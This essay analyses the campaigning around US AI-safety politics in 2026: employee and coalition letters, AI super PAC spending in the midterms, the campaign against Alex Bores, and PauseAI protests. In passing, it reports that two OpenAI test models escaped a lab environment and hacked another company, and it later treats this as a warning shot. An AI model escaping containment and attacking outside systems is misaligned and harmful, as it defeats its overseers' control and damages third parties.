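Even so, the letter surprised people who follow the companies closely. Mowshowitz became more hopeful, partly because he had not known such a letter could attract so much support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, revised his published probabilities for how governments and companies would handle AI. Officials, who mostly follow the field less closely, could learn at least as much from seeing senior staff at rival companies agree.

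Two of Mowshowitz's readers disagreed about whether this would matter in Washington. One, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that credible public signals were very useful in giving them cover to act. The other thought that employees' letters worked when they pressured management, as in 2023 when OpenAI's staff demanded that the board bring back Sam Altman. This reader expected employees to have as little say on national policy as the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons.

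### What followed the employees' letter

The companies moved further than the government did. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond the July request and called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, starting immediately. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei. The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

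Some of the July signatories then worked on the tools themselves. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. He proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" based partly on this measure and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures but warned that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how much of the company's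 AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

The letter probably doesn't explain all of this, even though the people and vocabulary are the same. Six days before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company. The first reason Amodei gave for his change of mind was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry a few days before Amodei's essay, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The July letter can hardly have changed Amodei's mind, since he signed it, but knowing that hundreds of his staff agreed may have made the essay easier to publish.

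There is also a commercial explanation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

The government's most visible replies came in September and responded more to Amodei than to the employees. Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising fears about things that would not happen, and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also quotes the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who accepted the need for "some guardrails" and wanted to hold one big meeting of industry leaders. Neither offered to support the international effort that the July signatories had requested.

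### The coalition's letter to the Senate

Four days after Amodei's essay, 20 organisations wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and the other senators. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the advocacy groups that signed the letter, has published the text (ARI, 2026). The signatories wanted any federal AI law to let the government, rather than the companies, set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They asked for compulsory independent evaluations of advanced models, including those a company uses only internally. They also wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed.

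Signing was easy for these groups, because most of them campaign for such rules anyway. A senator may have been impressed that AI safety groups signed alongside Consumer Reports, the children's group Common Sense Media, the democracy group Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The EU lobbyists whom De Bruycker and Beyers studied also did better in coalitions. Some of the organisations that signed could also ask supporters in a senator's state to call her office. This brings the letter closer to Kollman's signal than the other two, but it only hints that voters care, and actual calls would be better evidence.

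Senators were already working on the subject. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce a bill the following week. On 14 September Thune said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). The senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The day before the letter, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were separately urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

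The coalition cannot have caused any of this. It had more to gain on state laws, which the draft would have overridden, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Eight days after the letter, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. If the measure was a response to the coalition, it was disappointing, because the signatories had warned that transparency without binding standards would fall short. By 29 September the wider talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. The clearest evidence of the coalition's influence would be successive drafts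 of the bill showing that the clause on state laws shrank after 16 September, together with an explanation from Senate staff.

### Letters and incidents

All of the 2026 letters arrived amid alarming news, so any effect they seemed to have may have come from the news instead. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the co-founder of CeSIA who prefers private memos, argues that two events around Anthropic raised awareness of AI risk much more than any open letter had. One was the appearance of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company at first kept from general release. The other was the company's dispute with the Pentagon. He wrote this before the employees' letter of July 2026, so he was comparing these events with the 2023 letters and the Statement on Superintelligence.

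There are good reasons to accept this argument. Campaigners writing a letter can only assert that AI systems may escape control, whereas an official can see for herself that one has broken into a company. Officials also have little reason to suspect OpenAI of inventing a failure that embarrassed it. Segerie concludes that campaigners might do better to tell policymakers what to do, since a clear enough warning shot will make the danger obvious. Similarly, the September coalition pointed to the summer's incidents and whistleblowers, then used most of its letter to set out what a law should contain.

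Officials and journalists have to interpret an incident, and earlier letters may have prepared them to do so. A reporter who covered the extinction statement in 2023 already had a list of eminent people to call when Mythos appeared, and an idea of why a hacking model might matter beyond hacking. A colleague suggested to Segerie that outside pressure may have made it possible for insiders to push. He partly agreed, and said that serious coverage of AI risk in the English-language press had made it easier to get a hearing in many places.

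One of his observations counts against the idea that the letters prepared people. After Mythos, he says, people took cyberattacks more seriously, but not yet biological risks or loss of control. The extinction statement and the Statement on Superintelligence were about dangers well beyond hacking. If officials had learned from them how to interpret Mythos, concern should have spread beyond cyberattacks. This is one adviser's impression, though, and he works mostly with officials in continental Europe.

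Weekly polls that asked the same questions, including how important AI is compared with other issues, could provide better evidence of whether concern rises after a letter, after an incident or only when the two come together. The July letter would be a poor test because it came so soon after the OpenAI break-out. The Statement on Superintelligence would be a better one because no comparable break-out came just before it.

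Researchers could also count news stories by day and check how many early stories about Mythos mentioned a previous letter or quoted someone who had signed one. Officials' emails and meeting notes would be even more useful, because people asked a year later may remember the dramatic event and forget the letter that first made them curious. If officials who had never come across the letters reacted to Mythos as strongly as those who had, Segerie would probably be right.

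## Advertising, protest and election spending

Protest and issue advertising, which promotes a cause instead of a candidate, are both outside lobbying in Kollman's sense. Election spending is harder to classify. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It mostly tries to change who holds office, whereas Kollman's theory is about changing what sitting officials do. The theory still applies if the spending makes voters care more about the issue, or if legislators who see a colleague attacked over a bill become afraid to sponsor a similar one.

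### What voters thought about AI in 2026

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter AI rules (商傳媒, *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*, 2026). In the same poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers (International Business Times, *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules*, 2026). In another October poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

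Salience was much lower on most measures. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which issue Congress should put first. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm. Huang's *国际观察丨美国中期选举* (2026) gives AI's place in a Pew Research Center ranking, and Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) cites NBC's exit poll. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to guess what voters cared about.

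| What the poll asked | Source | Result for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one issue Congress should make its top priority | Navigator Research | 1% |
| What drove your vote | Mills | 1% |
| The importance of 16 issues | Huang | 11th place |
| Whether AI and data centres were a factor in your vote | Gage | 56% said a crucial or major one |
| Voters' three most important issues, as guessed by congressional staff | Punchbowl News | 6% |

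Respondents to the exit poll could presumably call several issues major factors, which may explain why the 56% seems to conflict with the other results. Salience is relative, so the rankings come closer to measuring it, though they may understate the effect of AI. Someone worried that a data centre will raise her electricity bill might well choose "the cost of living" if she can name only one issue. AI probably influenced a fair number of votes but was the deciding issue in few of them.

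Local ballot results show that data centres were unpopular in the places that voted, but not that the issue was salient. On 3 November voters opposed development in 40 of 41 contests. Mills reports that they approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But a ballot measure covers only one subject, so a voter can oppose a data centre without giving up anything else she wants. The results therefore don't show that a legislator who supported a data centre would have lost her seat.

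### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 and announced about $100 million in backing. Gage lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The network wants one federal AI law that would override state laws, and its donors argue that heavy regulation protects established companies and helps China. It spends through separate committees, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

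Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Its supporters think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for the companies that develop it. It also has a Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values, because it wants both parties to take up the issue. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million.

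Anthropic itself gave much more, but to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported the first $20 million in February 2026, and the total later reached $40 million. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the money on elections, which leaves issue advertising and direct lobbying. The money can still increase election spending indirectly, because if it covers the organisation's policy work, donors who would otherwise have paid for that work can give to its super PACs.

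By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million by 6 November. Supporters of lighter regulation spent $27.9 million and supporters of tighter regulation $44.4 million, which is surprising given how much attention Leading the Future's donors received. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, gives a far larger figure, over $180 million, but it counts what AI developers and wealthy individuals gave, including gifts to nonprofits. Donations may be saved or spent on something other than election advertising, and Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent.

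The two networks' advertisements also covered different subjects. Leading the Future's candidate advertisements rarely focused on AI. They praised Republicans for supporting Trump and attacked Democrats over immigration. Public First was more willing to mention AI. Early in 2026 it ran advertisements supporting Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, who had opposed overriding state AI laws, and Pete Ricketts, who wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China.

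### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the state's AI safety law. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. The district is safely Democratic, so the party's primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries nationwide.

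Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for working at Palantir, a data company that supplies the US immigration enforcement agency. Bores replied that he had left because of Palantir's work for the agency. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir, so the network probably chose the subject based more on what Manhattan Democrats disliked than on what its donors disliked.

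This campaign gave voters an argument about immigration, but politicians knew that Leading the Future had singled out Bores because of his AI bill. The campaign showed legislators that the network could hurt an AI bill's sponsor by spending against her, even if AI was not salient to her constituents.

A threat like this can have a large effect if the group aims it narrowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a super PAC can afford three campaigns on this scale. Each of the 435 House members would have a less than 1% chance of being targeted if the group chose at random from the whole House, but the chance would be 30% for each of the ten members who sponsored AI bills if it chose only from them.

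Bores lost. He said the spending had raised the profile of AI, which would make it an unintended case of conflict expansion. He may be right, though a defeated candidate has an obvious reason to say so, and national polls show little sign that AI became a leading concern. It is also hard to say how much the attacks hurt him, because he was running for an open seat in a crowded field and large sums supported him too. A cautious legislator could still take the result as a warning, since she cannot know whether he would have won without the attacks.

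### The retreat from contested races

The networks spent much less freely in the general election. In an analysis published on 29 October, five days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge based this on federal spending records and independent ratings of how close each race was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

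That explanation agrees with Kollman's theory, which predicts that groups with unpopular positions will avoid appealing to the public. The content of the advertisements is stronger evidence for the theory than the retreat is. Leading the Future, which had the less popular position, mostly advertised about other subjects, while candidates on the popular side were willing to talk about technology. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats aired advertisements against tech companies or data centres.

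It is less obvious why an unpopular industry would stop paying for advertisements that didn't mention it. The reason may be that opponents had begun telling voters who was paying. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC whose donors include teachers' unions and AI company employees, said it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic". If that works, an industry's support can lose a candidate more votes than its advertising wins.

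There are other reasons to stay out of close races, however:

- Contested general elections decide which party controls Congress. An industry that needs votes from both parties makes enemies by taking sides, but it can help choose the nominee in a safe seat without doing so.
- Money spent on a certain winner may buy goodwill. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, describes this as a strategy of cryptocurrency super PACs, which also use the easy wins to improve their published success rates.
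- A group may be saving money. Leading the Future described its work as a "multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028.

The cryptocurrency industry is a useful comparison because AI donors copied its methods. It also supported many safe candidates, yet it spent $64 million trying to keep one opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate in a contested Ohio race. An industry can therefore want to please both parties and win easily, and still spend on close races. This makes Claypool's explanation more plausible for Leading the Future. But Sledge's 5% covers AI super PACs on both sides, and Public First's position was popular, so unpopularity cannot be the whole reason for the retreat.

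### Paid-for supporters and obscure sponsors

Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, said it had a list of more than 500,000 supporters. In March 2026 the newsletter Transformer reported that the group had spent at least $500,000 on advertisements to build the list. If the actual spending was close to that minimum, each name cost about a dollar.

Transformer found the spending, but whether the list is astroturf is a matter of interpretation. The newsletter showed its own view by putting "grassroots" in quotation marks in its headline. People who respond to an advertisement may sincerely agree with it, and charities recruit supporters in the same way. The list would be astroturf if the group presented it as a movement that arose by itself. For an official, the cost of each name matters more than whether the list is called astroturf, because a name that costs a dollar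 is about as informative as the bulk letters in the earlier signalling example.

Super PACs have to disclose their donors, so the sponsorship of the Bores advertisements was not secret. But a viewer who sees that "Think Big" paid for an advertisement about immigration would have to look up the committee to learn that AI investors fund it. The name "Jobs and Democracy" doesn't reveal the connection to Public First either. Nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors, though Anthropic itself announced its gifts to Public First Action.

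### Protest and boycott

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its protests have usually been small. In June 2025 about 60 people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety information it had promised. Two months later 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI that made the same complaint.

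Attending a protest takes an afternoon and risks embarrassment, so each protester gives an official stronger evidence of concern than each name on a petition. But a turnout of sixty in a city of nine million also shows that very few people were willing to come. The parliamentarians' letter probably helped PauseAI more than the crowd did, and the group may have got the letter's signatures mainly through private contact. The demonstration did give PauseAI a specific, checkable complaint to bring to the parliamentarians.

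The case for working this way comes largely from Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US. In 2023 she argued that people worried about AI had relied too heavily on the inside game. Polls already showed that the public favoured slowing AI down, so campaigners only had to give people a way to act on that view. Campaigners with no access to lose can also ask openly for what they want, and their demand for a pause makes an insider's request for audits look moderate. Her argument about polls fits Kollman's finding that groups go public when they already have wide support. It is weaker on salience, because most people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast will not attend a march about it.

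One objection to protest is that it will provoke a backlash. Officials may associate concern about AI with the angriest people who express it, and then avoid the quieter groups too. Kollman's conflict expansion carries a related risk, because a public appeal also reaches opponents. There is little evidence either way on AI protests, which have mostly been too small for the general public to react to.

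Polarisation is the more serious worry for anyone who wants a law to last. If one party adopts AI regulation as its cause, the other may oppose it for that reason alone. The October poll offers mixed evidence on this. A clear majority of Republican voters favoured stricter rules, but their support was 19 points lower than Democrats'. The gap was 26 points on limiting data centre construction, which 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans favoured. Advertisements against data centres by Democratic candidates, who have far larger audiences than PauseAI, may widen that gap.

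QuitGPT, which began in early 2026, asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly in protest at Brockman's political donations. The boycott puts pressure on a company rather than on policymakers, so it is not outside lobbying. Cancelling is also a weak signal to officials, since a user can switch to a competing chatbot in a few minutes. The campaign's pledge against Leading the Future money comes closer to outside lobbying, because it makes an issue of who funds support for a politician. It has the same aim as Guardrails Alliance's effort to make Leading the Future's support embarrassing, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

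### The November results

Democrats won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to their 44, with some races still undecided, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm describes AI as a newly prominent issue and says candidates from both parties campaigned on its effects on jobs and electricity bills and on children's use of chatbots.

By Gage's count, Leading the Future supported Republicans in three competitive general-election races, and all three lost. It spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, whom her opponent, Annie Andrews, called "Data Center Darline". Federal records show $3.2 million in spending for Graham, while press reports put the sum at $4.8 million.

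Democrats won most of these races, so party explains the results almost as well as a voter backlash against AI money does. The four Democrats whom Gage lists as Public First's candidates all won, while four of its five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat the Republican backed by Public First.

The same problem affects the most impressive record of the election. Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, claim eleven defeats in eleven attempts between them. Both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total is ten candidates, and nine of them were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The national swing cannot explain his defeat, but many things besides AI could have decided a single race.

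Analysts disagreed about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victory. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victory at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and the issue rankings favour this view.

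Hashim nevertheless thought the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely. Democrats had called AI a priority and would need fewer compromises, and members of Congress would fear industry super PACs less after seeing them lose. He expected Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that would set tough safety standards, require testing and government approval for the most powerful models, and override state laws more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill.

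Hashim's point about fear is closest to Kollman's theory. AI regulation was already popular, and legislators knew it. If the threat of a campaign like the one against Bores had been holding some of them back, they could now act on the issue even though few voters ranked it first. But Hashim was writing the morning after the election, and Leading the Future still had unspent money for the next one.

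WilmerHale also expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, and listed oversight first among its predictions. It told companies to prepare for hearings, document requests and subpoenas on subjects such as chip exports, military AI and how developers test their models. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) likewise predicted that many committees would include AI and data centres in their investigations. Law firms have an incentive to predict investigations, because they earn money from clients who fear them, but their forecast is safer than Hashim's because a committee can issue a subpoena without the president's agreement.

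A bill would need President Trump's signature. Hashim thought that defeat might make Trump more willing to sign, and that AI companies would soften their opposition as they prepared for a possible Democratic president in 2028. If Trump refused, Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. WilmerHale calculated that this would take about 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted in favour.
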